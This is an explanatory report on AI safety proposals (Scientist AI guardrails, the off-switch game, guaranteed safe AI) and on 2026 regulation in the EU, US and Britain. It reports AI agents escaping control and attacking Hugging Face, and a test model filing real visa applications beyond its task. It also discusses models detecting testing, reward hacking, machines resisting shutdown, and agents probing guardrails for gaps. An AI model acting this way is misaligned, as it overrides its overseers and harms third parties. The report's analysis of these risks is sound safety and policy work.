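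### Who controls the switch

A system that can find and disable every AI chip would give its operator great power. A government could use its records to see which companies, universities or newspapers run large models, or withhold licences from its critics. A country that can switch off chips abroad could threaten to do so in a trade dispute. Anyone who stole the key that signs licences could authorise forbidden runs or, with some designs, disable other people's machines.

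Scher and colleagues accept that their plan could serve authoritarian purposes, but they consider the alternative worse. They argue that if a company builds a superintelligence that obeys it, one to ten people might control the most powerful technology. This argument is persuasive only to readers who expect superintelligence fairly soon. Someone who shares LeCun's view would think the plan introduces new surveillance powers to prevent an unlikely event.

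The design of the system can reduce the danger for both groups. A location check reveals less than a record of every workload, and a sensor that reports only "training" or "not training" reveals less than an inspector with access to the data. Governments could also require several countries to sign each licence, so that no country could switch off another's chips on its own. However, any one of them could then block a licence for political reasons.

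Buyers will also consider what the system's operator could do to them. A company in Malaysia that fears a remote off-switch can look for chips from a Chinese manufacturer, even if they are slower. If many buyers did so, the supply of AI chips would spread across more companies, and a registry that covered only American designs would miss a growing share of the world's compute.

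## Building AI systems that are safe by design

Chip registries, air gaps and embedded evaluators help people control AI systems that may misbehave. Several scientists also propose changing what developers build, so that authorities have less to police. An AI system with no goals of its own would not need monitoring for hidden ones, although someone would still have to confirm that the developer had built it that way.

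The incidents of 2026 made this idea more urgent. In September, Bengio wrote in *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* that AI agents had done things that would be crimes if people did them, and that it was worth asking why before deciding how to respond. He and his colleagues at LawZero blame the usual way of training AI. Models first learn to imitate human text, which may teach them human drives such as self-preservation. Developers then reward them for answers that people like, which can teach them to flatter or deceive.

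### A predictor without goals

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, proposed Scientist AI as an alternative to AI agents. It would explain and predict events without acting to bring them about. One part would generate theories that explain the data, and another would use those theories to answer questions with probabilities. Researchers could use it in their work, including work on more capable AI, and companies could use it to check what their AI agents are about to do.

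A later paper, *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), describes two changes to training that should keep goals out of the system. The first is to separate facts from claims. Suppose the training data include a web page that says a vaccine causes blindness. An ordinary language model learns to continue pages like this one. Scientist AI would instead learn that a particular website made the claim on a particular date, and would have to estimate separately whether the claim is true. If a thousand other pages repeat the claim, the best explanation may be that people copied one another. Only direct measurements, proofs and the results of computer programs would count as facts from the start.

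The second change is that training never rewards the predictor for what happens after it answers. For example, a bank might ask how likely its customers are to withdraw all their money at once. A public forecast of 90% might come true by causing a panic, while a forecast of 5% might come true by calming everyone. A system rewarded for turning out to be right could learn to make whichever forecast was easier to fulfil. In LawZero's design, a separate program would choose between such forecasts using criteria that people can audit, such as which would do less harm.

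This second rule would be inconvenient for developers, who normally release a model, watch how it performs and keep the version that does best. Under the rule, they could not choose between versions based on what happened after release, even to find the safer one. They could only add their observations to the data for a later training run.

### Blocking a dangerous action

Used as a guardrail, the predictor estimates the chance that an agent's next action will cause harm, and blocks the action if the chance is too high. *AI Safety* (2026), which presents Scientist AI as one part of a larger system of checks, gives the example of an agent that proposes to install a software patch. Suppose the predictor has three theories about the patch:

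| Theory | Weight | Chance of harm if the theory is true | Weight × chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| The patch works as described | 0.7 | 0.001 | 0.0007 |
| The patch contains an ordinary bug | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.002 |
| The patch opens a back door for attackers | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.05 |

Each theory's weight is the probability that the predictor assigns to it given the evidence. Adding up the last column gives an average risk of about 0.053. If the operator blocks only actions with a risk above 0.1, the agent is allowed to install the patch, despite a one-in-ten chance that it contains a back door.

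Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, assume that one of the theories is right but that it is unknown which. For safety, they suggest relying on the theory that predicts the most harm, after allowing for its plausibility, instead of averaging the theories. One of their rules picks the theory with the highest figure in the last column. In this example, the rule picks the back-door theory, which predicts harm with a probability of 0.5, so the guardrail blocks the patch.

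More evidence can unblock the patch. Suppose a test that would expose a back door nine times out of ten finds nothing. The weight of the back-door theory falls from 10% to about 1.1%, but it still has the highest figure in the last column, so the patch stays blocked. If a second test of the same quality also finds nothing, the weight falls to about 0.1%, provided the two tests are independent. The bug theory now has the highest figure, and because it predicts only a 1% chance of harm, the agent may go ahead.

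The researchers prove that, with enough data, this rule never underestimates the true risk. The proof assumes that the true theory is among the candidates and that the world stays the same while the data come in, which is unrealistic for an agent that changes its surroundings.

They propose a second rule for a changing world. It blocks an action if any theory with enough weight predicts too much harm. A theory has enough weight if it holds at least a fraction α of the combined weight of itself and all the likelier theories. In the example, this rule blocks the patch if α is 0.1 or less. To be 95% confident that the rule will never underestimate the risk, however, α has to be below one-twentieth of the weight that the true theory had at the start. If that weight was 10%, α must be below 0.005, and a theory with a weight of half a per cent can then be enough to block an action. The exact limit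 on α is unknown because nobody knows which theory is true.

The researchers' one experiment shows how much such caution can reduce an agent's earnings. They simulated an agent that chose among the ten arms of a slot machine for up to 25 turns. The machine exploded if a payout was too high. Over 10,000 games, a guardrail with a very low α prevented most explosions by rejecting almost every action, so the agent earned little. With α close to 1, the guardrail rarely intervened and the machine often exploded. Settings in between did about as well as using the average risk, so the experiment does not show a clear advantage for the cautious rule.

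A risk limit that looks low for one action can also be far too high for a long series of actions. If every action in the game carried a 10% risk, the machine would explode in about 93% of full-length games. To keep the total risk below 1% over the roughly 17,000 actions of the Hugging Face attack, a guardrail would have to limit the risk of each action to about six in ten million, and nobody can yet estimate such small risks reliably.

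In the 2026 paper, Bengio and colleagues set one limit for each answer and another for the system's total risk. They also measure risk differently, by how much releasing an answer would raise the log-odds of harm, ln(p/(1−p)), compared with withholding it. An answer that raises the probability of harm from 0.1% to 1% adds 2.3 on this scale, while one that raises it from 50% to 59% adds 0.36. With a limit of 1, the guardrail would block the first answer and allow the second, although the second adds ten times as much probability of harm. The scale suits rare disasters better than situations that are already dangerous. The rule also assumes that withholding an answer is safe, which isn't true if the answer would have warned a hospital about an attack.

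An agent might also look for harmful actions that the guardrail fails to block. If the guardrail misses only 1 in 1,000 harmful plans, an agent that tries 1,000 different ones has a 63% chance of getting at least one through. Operators could reduce this chance by stopping an agent after the guardrail blocks a few of its plans. The 2024 paper lists such loopholes among its open problems.

### What the safety argument proves

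A guardrail offers no protection if the predictor itself is deceptive. The main result of the 2026 paper is an upper limit on the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor:

chance of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R

Before training, a vast number of predictors are possible. R is the largest share of dangerous predictors among those that fit the training data about equally well, and C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. If R were one in a billion and C were a thousand, the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a million.

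Those figures are invented, because nobody has measured R or C. Bengio and colleagues give reasons to expect both to be small. A predictor would have to underestimate the danger in many related questions and keep its answers consistent to help cause a disaster, and random errors would rarely form such a pattern. Training also never rewards the predictor for the consequences of its answers, so it doesn't directly push the predictor toward that pattern.

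Critics can object that a neural network might develop goals anyway, as a by-product of learning to predict people who have them. Bengio and colleagues admit that the network could hold beliefs it cannot express in words, which inspection could miss. They reply that a hidden goal would be dangerous only if it produced a coordinated pattern of errors, which their formula already covers. The reply is logically sound, but it makes the whole safety argument depend on the two unmeasured numbers.

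The paper also leaves important parts of the system unbuilt. It lists requirements for the software that would separate facts from claims but supplies no algorithm. It acknowledges that outsiders could hardly confirm from a predictor's answers alone that its training had ignored consequences, so a regulator would have to inspect the training process. The argument does not cover deliberate misuse, honest mistakes or agents that people build on top of the predictor. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) calls the work a formal case that rests on assumptions, and proposes experiments to test them.

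### LawZero in 2026

In January, Fortune (2026) described Bengio as strikingly more optimistic than before. By November he expected things to go wrong sooner than he had thought, because of the cyber capabilities of Anthropic's Mythos and the attack on Hugging Face. He told CBS News that LawZero had therefore shifted its research to shorter-term goals. It now aims to show that developers can train AI without causing reward hacking, in which a model cheats to get a high score instead of doing the task.

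In Bengio's comparison with speeding drivers, he wants drivers to keep to the limit everywhere because they believe God is watching. Those drivers still want to reach their destination, so the comparison fits a well-behaved agent better than a predictor with no goals. This suggests that LawZero's short-term work may be less radical than the original proposal.

In July, LawZero had about 40 employees and had not decided what its eventual product would be (Patriquin, 2026, *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI*). Its immediate aim was to build a guardrail for other companies' models. In September, Canada and Germany promised it 300 million Canadian dollars, which will pay for a Berlin office and its own computing infrastructure (BetaKit, *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany*). Each government is contributing roughly half (TVN24,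 *Wspólny projekt Kanady i Niemiec. Pomaga jeden z ojców chrzestnych AI*). LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027 (Be Giant, *How to keep AI in check?*).

LawZero has yet to publish a test of a complete Scientist AI. An experiment on its research page used existing models with 8 to 32 billion weights. Researchers disturbed each model's internal signals while it processed a particular sentence, and the models could often identify that sentence with perfect accuracy. Some training methods cause similar disturbances, so a model might be able to detect when it is being trained as well as when it is being tested.

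Scientist AI's probabilities should agree with one another, and *Latent Coherence* (Potash, 2026) provides some outside evidence on this property. Suppose a model gives a 60% chance that a news source is careful, and a 90% chance that the source's report is true if it is careful or 50% if it is careless. The overall chance that the report is true should then be 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.5, or 74%. If the model's answer is 85% when asked directly, its answers contradict each other, and a guardrail's decision could depend on how someone phrased the question.

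Potash put such questions to seven current models, none of which had LawZero's training. On average, the direct answers of GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 differed by less than two percentage points from what their other answers implied. The answers of Claude Haiku 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash were less consistent, and rewording the questions did not eliminate the inconsistency.

If ordinary training can already produce such consistent answers, consistency alone is a weak reason to adopt a new design. Consistent answers can still be wrong, and on Potash's scale, GPT-6.1 Sol's errors were about four times as large as its contradictions. The test may be more useful as a warning sign. Within every model, answers with large contradictions were on average at least twice as far from the truth as consistent ones, and an operator can look for contradictions without knowing the right answer.

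### Proving safety from a model of the world

David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse, Bengio, Russell, Max Tegmark and others set out a more general approach in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). As Bengio and colleagues summarise it, a guaranteed safe AI system needs a world model that describes how things work, a safety specification that defines which outcomes are unacceptable, and a verifier that checks whether an action or plan could lead to those outcomes.

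For example, an AI system might control the inlet valve of a water tank that holds 100 litres. Up to 11 litres a minute flow in, and at least 2 litres a minute drain out. The valve takes a minute to close, and the system starts closing it when the water reaches 90 litres. The world model consists of these facts, and the specification is that the tank must never overflow. The verifier calculates that the water can reach at most 90 + 11 − 2 = 99 litres, so the controller is safe.

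If a leaf blocks the drain, however, the water can reach 101 litres and the tank overflows. The calculation is correct, but the world model does not include leaves. For a general-purpose AI, the world model would have to cover computer networks, living cells and human behaviour, and any omission could matter. The specification is just as difficult, because "do not harm anyone" has no precise meaning, unlike "do not overflow".

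The proposal allows for some of this uncertainty. The world model can combine many weighted theories, as in the patch example, and the verifier can give a probability instead of a proof. The guardrail in the 2024 paper gives a probability, while Russell's proof-checking chips would enforce a proof requirement in hardware. Such guarantees are most realistic for systems with a narrow task and well-understood physics, such as a power grid controller. Bengio and colleagues call it an open question whether anyone can carry out the full programme.

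### A machine that accepts the off switch

An AI system that pursues a goal may have a reason to stop people from switching it off, since it cannot achieve the goal once it is off. *The Off-Switch Game*, a 2016 paper by Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Anca Dragan, Pieter Abbeel and Russell, shows mathematically how uncertainty can remove that reason.

In the game, a machine is considering an action but does not know whether the person it works for would want it. Suppose there is a 60% chance that the action is worth +10 to the person and a 40% chance that it is worth −10. The machine can act immediately, switch itself off, or propose the action and let the person decide. Switching itself off is worth 0. The other two options are worth:

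- acting: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−10) = 2
- deferring: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6

Deferring to a person is worth more because a person who judges correctly will allow a good action and stop a bad one. The machine should therefore not disable its off switch, even without a separate rule about obedience.

This depends on the machine's uncertainty and on the person's judgement. If the machine is certain that the action is good, deferring gains it nothing, and even a short delay makes acting the better choice. If the person sometimes makes the wrong decision, deferring can become worse than acting:

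| Machine's confidence that the action is good | Value of acting | Value of deferring to a perfect judge | Value of deferring to someone who is wrong 10% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2 | 6 | 5 |
| 95% | 9 | 9.5 | 8.5 |
| 100% | 10 | 10 | 9 |

With these payoffs, the machine should defer only if the person is less likely to be wrong than the machine. As AI systems become more capable and confident, fewer people will meet this condition, so the incentive to defer weakens just as the off switch becomes more important. The machine's confidence may also be misplaced. In 2018, Ryan Carey showed that a machine with a mistaken model of what people want can ignore the off switch even though its designers meant it to be uncertain.

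Russell argues that designers should build machines that always remain uncertain about what people want. The game-theoretic model behind this proposal shows why such uncertainty would help, but not how to train a large neural network to stay uncertain in the right way. It is also impractical for agents that take thousands of actions to ask a person about each one, so a real system would have to work out which decisions are important enough to refer to a person.

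### Protective instincts and built-in objectives

Hinton doubts that people can keep control of machines much more intelligent than they are. At a conference in Las Vegas in August 2025, he suggested giving AI something like maternal instincts. He said a baby controlling its mother is the only good example of a less intelligent being controlling a more intelligent one. A very capable system might be able to rewrite its own code, but Hinton thinks one that cared about people would not want to remove that care, just as most mothers would not choose to stop loving their children.

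Hinton wants to give AI systems a maternal instinct, whereas Bengio thinks human drives are part of the problem and wants a system without any. Hinton's approach could still work if companies insist on building agents, which Bengio's predictor cannot replace. But an AI system with maternal instincts might overrule people to protect them, as a good mother overrules her toddler, and might not let them switch it off. Hinton has also said that he does not know how to build such instincts.

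LeCun's *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022) describes a system that uses a world model to predict the results of possible actions and then picks the plan with the lowest "cost". Part of the cost measures how far the plan falls short of the task, and designers would add other parts as guardrails that the system could not change.

LeCun argues that his system would be easier to control than today's language models because it would choose between plans by comparing their total penalties. Language models produce text one token at a time and need not compare plans in this way. Suppose a kitchen robot using his system has to fetch a cup. The short route has a task penalty of 2 and a 30% chance of knocking over a child, which designers have given a penalty of 100. Its total penalty is 32 (2 plus 30% of 100). A longer route past the table has a task penalty of 5 and no such risk,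 so the robot takes it.

Part of this design exists. In June 2025, Meta released V-JEPA 2, a world model that learned from more than a million hours of video. After further training on about 62 hours of robot recordings, it could plan simple tasks for a robot arm, such as picking up an object and putting it elsewhere. Designers would still have to write a cost function for everything that an intelligent system must not do, and LeCun has not shown how to do this for open-ended tasks. A system that searches for the lowest-cost plan will also tend to find plans whose dangers its world model has missed. In the kitchen example, the robot would take the short route if its world model failed to recognise the child.

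LeCun called Hinton's suggestion a simplified version of what he himself had been saying for years, and named empathy and submission to humans as the two most important guardrails. They agree on the kind of objective an AI system should have, but neither can yet write it down in a form a computer could use.

| Proposal | What its supporters have worked out | What is still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Scientist AI | Training requirements, guardrail rules, a safety argument with conditions | Software to separate facts from claims; a test of the whole system |
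| Guaranteed safe AI | The three components and how they fit together | A world model and specification for general-purpose AI |
| Off-switch game | An exact mathematical model | A way to keep a large model properly uncertain |
| LeCun's architecture | The main parts; a world model for simple robot tasks | Guardrail costs for open-ended tasks |
| Hinton's protective instincts | The aim | A training method |

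### One-third of research budgets

Filling these gaps will take money and researchers. In the 2024 *Science* paper, Bengio, Hinton and their co-authors asked large technology companies and public funders to spend at least one-third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use. They cited an estimate that only 1 to 3% of AI publications were about safety.

Publications are a poor measure of spending, but the leading companies do not routinely publish the share of their research budgets that goes to safety, so outsiders cannot tell how far they are from one-third. The best-known promise came from OpenAI, which said in July 2023 that it would devote 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to a team working on controlling superintelligence. It dissolved the team less than a year later, and people familiar with the work told reporters that the team had never received close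 to that share.

If a company spent $9 billion a year on AI research, a third for safety would be $3 billion, more than ten times what Canada and Germany have promised LawZero. But because safety work overlaps with work on capabilities, a company could reach the target largely by relabelling what it already does. To check compliance, an authority would need a common definition of safety work and access to the company's accounts.

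The proposal would not necessarily slow AI development either. A company that spends $100 million on capabilities and nothing on safety could meet the target by adding $50 million for safety, without cutting its work on capabilities. This makes the proposal easier for companies to accept than a pause, but safety research would then have to produce results faster than capabilities grow.

### Scale, cost and adoption

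None of these designs has worked at the scale of a frontier model. Bengio says a guardrail AI has to be at least as smart as the agent it monitors, and that LawZero wants to demonstrate its method so that donors, governments or companies will pay to train a frontier-scale version (TRT World's *Scientist launches AI to detect rogue systems attempting to deceive humans*). If he is right, a small working model in 2027 would be encouraging but would not show that the method can control the strongest agents. A full-scale version would also need the kind of training run that a compute cap is meant to prevent, so an authority would have to decide whether to exempt it.

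A predictor that capable would be dangerous if someone malicious controlled it. That person could ask which of a hundred actions would be most likely to bring down a power grid, carry it out, and ask again. A short program could automate these steps, turning the predictor into an agent. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantees do not prevent this use. LawZero would therefore have to protect its model's weights as carefully as the companies whose models it wants to monitor.

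Companies may also resist the loss of capability. LawZero's claim that there is no trade-off between accuracy and safety may be true of the predictor's answers, but customers also pay for agents that complete tasks. If a guardrail wrongly blocks 1% of harmless actions, it will interrupt about 40% of tasks that take 50 actions. Checking each action with a second model of similar size also adds computing costs and delays. Banks and hospitals might accept these drawbacks for reliability, but a company racing to automate its own research probably would not.

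The most basic weakness of a safe design is that it does nothing about developers who do not use it. LawZero hopes to work with companies such as the Canadian developer Cohere, and its executive director, Sam Ramadori, told Patriquin that his team would celebrate if other companies' models became so safe that nobody bought LawZero's product. Companies have some reason to cooperate, because insurers have been reluctant to cover losses caused by AI. Bengio's proposed licences would give them a stronger reason, because developers would have to prove their systems safe and might find this easier with a predictor than with an agent.

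A developer that adopts a guardrail still controls it. The guardrail runs on the company's computers, and the company can switch it off for a test, as OpenAI did with other safeguards before the attack on Hugging Face. The company could also raise the limit on acceptable risk, for example from a 1% chance of harm to 10%, and outsiders would see only that its agents had become more useful.

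## What regulators can enforce today

To enforce a law against companies loosening their guardrails, a regulator would need legal power, staff, money, access to models and data centres, and the technical means to test them. A shortage of one can make the others useless. An agency with a legal right to see a model, for example, learns little if nobody there can test it.

No authority had all five in late 2026. The European Union has the strongest legal powers over AI models, but most of the companies it supervises do their work elsewhere. Britain pays for some of the best government testers, but they have to ask for access. The United States could reach the leading companies most easily, but it has given its testing centre little money and no power to impose penalties.

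### What the European Commission may do

The EU's AI Act has imposed duties on providers of general-purpose models since 2 August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. Providers of models with systemic risk must test them for weaknesses, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from cyberattacks, according to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). Publishing a model under an open licence does not exempt its developer from these duties. Providers of models already on sale before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

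The Commission can demand documents and information from a provider, and can fine a provider that gives false answers. It can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, using the model's programming interface or source code. If it finds a serious risk, it can require the provider to reduce that risk, or to restrict the model's availability on the European market, withdraw it or recall it. The maximum fine is 3% of the provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

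The Commission first used these powers in late August 2026, when it sent requests for information to more than 30 companies. In TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*, Commissioner Henna Virkkunen explained that about ten companies with the most advanced models had to answer questions on safety, while about 20 had to explain what data they had trained on and how they handled copyright. OpenAI, Anthropic and some Chinese companies received requests, which do not mean that the Commission suspects a breach. The Commission also sent guidance on how outsiders should evaluate the models. It was still reviewing the answers in October.

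The Commission's AI Office, which does this work, had more than 125 staff in 2025. Many of them work on other matters, such as research funding and support for European companies. A panel of 60 independent scientists advises the office and can alert it to dangerous models. In 2025 the Commission also offered contracts worth about €9 million for technical help in assessing models and their risks, including the risk that people lose control of them. Virkkunen acknowledges that models have become harder to evaluate and that the work takes time and great expertise.

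### Testing Virkkunen's claim

In August 2026, Virkkunen called loss of control one of the most serious security risks (Cakirtekin, 2026, *EU technology chief warns of AI losing human control*). In October she said that the EU has sufficient tools to deal with AI systems that escape human control, and that the AI Act's rules cover a model's whole life cycle. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face three weeks before the Commission's powers began, but the attack is still a good test of her claim.

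The EU AI Act requires providers of the most advanced models to assess and reduce systemic risks from developing a model as well as from selling or using it. A voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI and Anthropic have signed, lists loss of control among the risks these providers must assess. If a company sold a model in Europe without taking that risk seriously, the European Commission could fine it.

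However, the Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. The Hugging Face attack took place during a test, and one of the models involved was unreleased. The Commission's guidelines treat a model's life cycle as starting with its main training run, so the Commission could argue that the Act covers OpenAI's precautions in the test once the model is on sale in Europe. That argument is much weaker for a model that a company never sells and uses only to develop other models.

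The Commission's power to intervene is also too limited for such a case. Withdrawing a model from the European market would not end a test on computers in the United States, and the Act's rules on general-purpose models do not give inspectors the right to enter data centres there. The agents were loose for four days, and the Commission would need far longer to request information, evaluate the model and hear the company's defence.

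Virkkunen's claim is therefore reasonable for models that companies sell in Europe, where the threat of a fine can make developers more careful beforehand. For an unreleased model that has already escaped, the Commission would have to rely on the developer to shut it down.

### What EU leaders concluded in Dublin

On 13 November 2026, Hinton spoke to EU heads of government at an informal meeting in Dublin. He warned them of "runaway AI" and called for global regulation, initiated by Europe, according to McCurry, in *AI should be for benefit rather than ‘ruination’ of mankind*. Commission president Ursula von der Leyen said the leaders had discussed how to control new frontier models, and compared this to testing medicines before their release. She called the AI Act imperfect but said the EU now receives praise for regulating AI first.

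The leaders did not give the Commission new powers. The meeting was not meant to produce immediate decisions, according to Le Monde, cited in Arab48's *قمة أوروبية تبحث تحديات الذكاء الاصطناعي واستثمارات بـ500 مليار يورو* (2026). InfoCom reported that António Costa, who chairs the leaders' meetings, concluded that people will trust AI only under clear oversight. He also concluded that the EU's experience with the Act can help it shape international standards through the G7, the G20 and the United Nations. The leaders will return to the subject on 5 February 2027.

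Much of the discussion was about investment. Von der Leyen said Europe's technological independence would need at least €500 billion, and the leaders called for adopting AI faster while controlling its risks, according to Boursorama's *L'Europe veut saisir le "tournant" de l'IA* (2026). The leaders' briefing note lists Europe's dependence on foreign suppliers for computing power, advanced models, chips and cloud services. Spending on European models could eventually strengthen enforcement, because a government that relies on a company's model will hesitate to ban it.

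### The American testing centre

The U.S. government's main body for evaluating frontier models is the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), a small division of the Commerce Department that was until recently the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). It can test models that companies provide, but it cannot fine companies or forbid them to release a model.

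Congress allocated $10 million to the centre for the 2026 financial year, out of $1.85 billion for its parent agency, NIST, according to *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026). That is about half a per cent of NIST's money, and a company with yearly revenue of $40 billion takes in as much in a little over two hours. The sum is a maximum, because the text quoted in Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 appropriations tech funding in commerce justice and science bill* reads "up to" $10 million. IFP puts the centre's operating budget at $15 million, so it may have had other funds.

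IFP wants to raise the centre's budget to at least $84 million and its staff to 184 people. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to President Trump, has recommended $50 million to $100 million. IFP considers autonomy more important than size, and would let the centre place its own staff inside AI companies and report directly to a senior official.

The centre has recently lost some of its autonomy. It has no permanent head and has stopped publishing its research, and its officials were asked to report informally to a White House office, according to AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety*. In October, the White House planned to move three of the centre's senior officials closer to the president's advisers (CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*). Supporters think the change could give the centre more influence and perhaps more money. Critics fear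 the White House could soften or suppress its findings to please the industry. While the centre publishes nothing, outsiders cannot tell which group is right, and state attorneys general and courts cannot use its test results.

Since June, the centre has helped review models before their release. Executive Order 14409 told a group led by the National Security Agency to design a framework under which developers give the government access for up to 30 days before release, according to De Mooy's *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (2026). An earlier draft had set the period at 90 days. Trump put off signing it after the industry objected, according to PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026). Thirty days may be enough to find an obvious danger, but it leaves little time to develop new tests for a model with unexpected abilities. Congress would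 also have to pass a law before companies could be fined for ignoring the order, because an executive order cannot create a fine.

### Export controls

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces export controls, has much stronger powers. It can forbid chip sales abroad and fine violators up to twice the value of the transaction, and wilful violations can lead to prison. These powers also cover AI models, and the government relied on them when Anthropic suspended two of its models in 2026.

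The bureau has limited capacity to enforce export controls. In the 2025 financial year, it had a budget of about $191 million to control exports of everything from aircraft parts to chips, and a single export-control officer was responsible for Southeast Asia and Australia. One person can visit only a small share of the data centres in that region. The location checks in the Chip Security Act would help the bureau decide which ones to visit.

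### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, six companies signed a voluntary accord that commits them to four layers of oversight, including internal and external audits and board scrutiny, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. Trump calls the accord "morally binding", and the White House has considered giving it legal force.

On 3 December, administration officials and the companies agreed on dates, which appear in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026):

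| Date | What the companies said they would do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor model safety |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a process for controls that keep models out of systems they should not enter |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum standards for internal controls in place |
| 31 January 2027 | Aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance |

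The dates make the accord easier to check, since anyone can ask in January whether a company has hired an auditor. But each company chooses and pays its own auditor, and could meet a deadline with weak standards.

The government has some recourse if a signatory breaks its word. The Federal Trade Commission can sue companies that deceive the public, so a company that falsely claimed to have an independent auditor would risk a lawsuit. A company that openly left the accord would be much harder to sue because it would not have deceived anyone. The commission's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, is one of the leaders of Trump's new AI task force.

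### A duty to report, without a stated penalty

Trump created that task force, the Super Intelligence Force, on 4 October under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. It has 120 days, until about 1 February 2027, to recommend what role the government should play. Cybernews' *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI* reports, citing the Wall Street Journal, that the group is chartered to propose ways to strengthen the response to incidents "under existing authorities". The group can therefore coordinate agencies that already have legal powers, but it has not received new ones.

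Its first test came within days. Hoefer's *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (2026) describes how a model that Anthropic was testing failed to open a practice copy of a government form, found the real one on a State Department website and submitted it there. The model filed 20 incomplete visa applications. UA.News' *US requires AI companies to report incidents* dates one to May and 19 to August. Anthropic discovered the incidents only in late September and itself reported them to the government, so the May application had gone unexplained for about four months.

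The task force responded that companies must report such incidents immediately and repair any harm, and that this was "not optional". It did not say what penalties a company would face for reporting late or failing to act, according to RMF24's *Incydent z AI. Model wysyłał fałszywe wnioski wizowe i zgłosił fikcyjne zabójstwo*. In MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026), Clayton said of products that hack websites, "If your product does that, you are responsible." But the task force can only enforce existing laws, and Congress has not yet passed one that imposes these duties.

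At its first formal meeting, in mid-October, the task force asked Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, to design the reporting process. It warned that a "failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). The process will need a precise definition of an incident. NIST's October guidance covers only actions that an agent was not instructed to take. It treats an agent tricked by an attacker as instructed, according to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* (2026). If the compulsory process copied this definition, a company could avoid reporting an incident by claiming that a hidden message on a website had misled its agent.

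In an unconfirmed account, Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting* reports that the task force is urging agencies to limit the liability of companies that report critical incidents. This would encourage companies to report, much as protections in American aviation encourage pilots to report their mistakes. It would also reduce the penalty for the incident itself, so the government would need a separate and larger penalty for hiding an incident.

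The Justice Department can prosecute companies under existing laws. On 5 November it announced its own task force to coordinate criminal and civil cases involving AI. In the founding memorandum, the department focuses on misuse by foreign states, criminals and fraudsters, and asks for advice on laws that promote innovation "without burdensome regulation", according to National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026). The task force also takes over the work of a group that the department set up in January 2026 to challenge state AI laws in court, so the same officials may both prosecute AI companies and sue states for regulating them.

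### State laws

California's SB 53 has been in force since 1 January 2026. Large frontier developers must publish a safety framework and follow it, report critical safety incidents to the state and protect whistleblowers. The attorney general can ask a court for penalties of up to $1 million per violation. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It requires companies to report incidents within 72 hours and allows penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Illinois has adopted the third state law of this kind.

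These laws are broader than the AI Act in one respect, because they cover models that companies use only internally. But IFP points out that neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act would have required OpenAI to disclose the Hugging Face attack. In California, for instance, companies normally have to report a loss of control only if it has killed or injured someone, and the attack did neither. This threshold can leave the state unaware of near-misses that it could act on before anyone is hurt.

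The penalties are also small for the largest companies. A company with $40 billion in yearly revenue takes in $1 million in about 13 minutes. California sued OpenAI in November over 80 alleged incidents. If each counted as a separate violation of SB 53, the maximum penalty would be $80 million, or about 18 hours of such a company's revenue. The suit may cost OpenAI more if a court orders it to change how it operates.

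Three bills in Congress would close some of the gaps. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in July 2026, would require companies to report critical incidents within 72 hours, including those involving internal models, and to send the Commerce Department confidential assessments of catastrophic risks from internal use. The AI Incident Reporting Act, from June, would cover internal models that can substantially speed up or automate AI research. A third would strengthen protection for whistleblowers. IFP thinks the three would work well together. They would give the federal government much of the information it lacks, though the Commerce Department would also need staff to read the reports.

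### Britain's testers need permission

Britain's AI Security Institute is the best-funded government agency that regularly tests frontier models. AP reports that the American centre's $10 million is about one-eighth of the British institute's budget, which implies around $80 million a year. The institute had more than 100 technical staff in 2025. Its simulated attacks have produced some of the most detailed public evidence about GPT-6 Astra.

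The institute cannot legally demand a model or delay its release. It tests what companies choose to share, and in September 2026 Washington influenced that choice. Anthropic did not give it Claude Mythos 5.1 before the launch on 1 September, although American bodies had access. Later that month, the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the institute until U.S. authorities had tested them, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*. A U.S. official said this was because "they're American companies".

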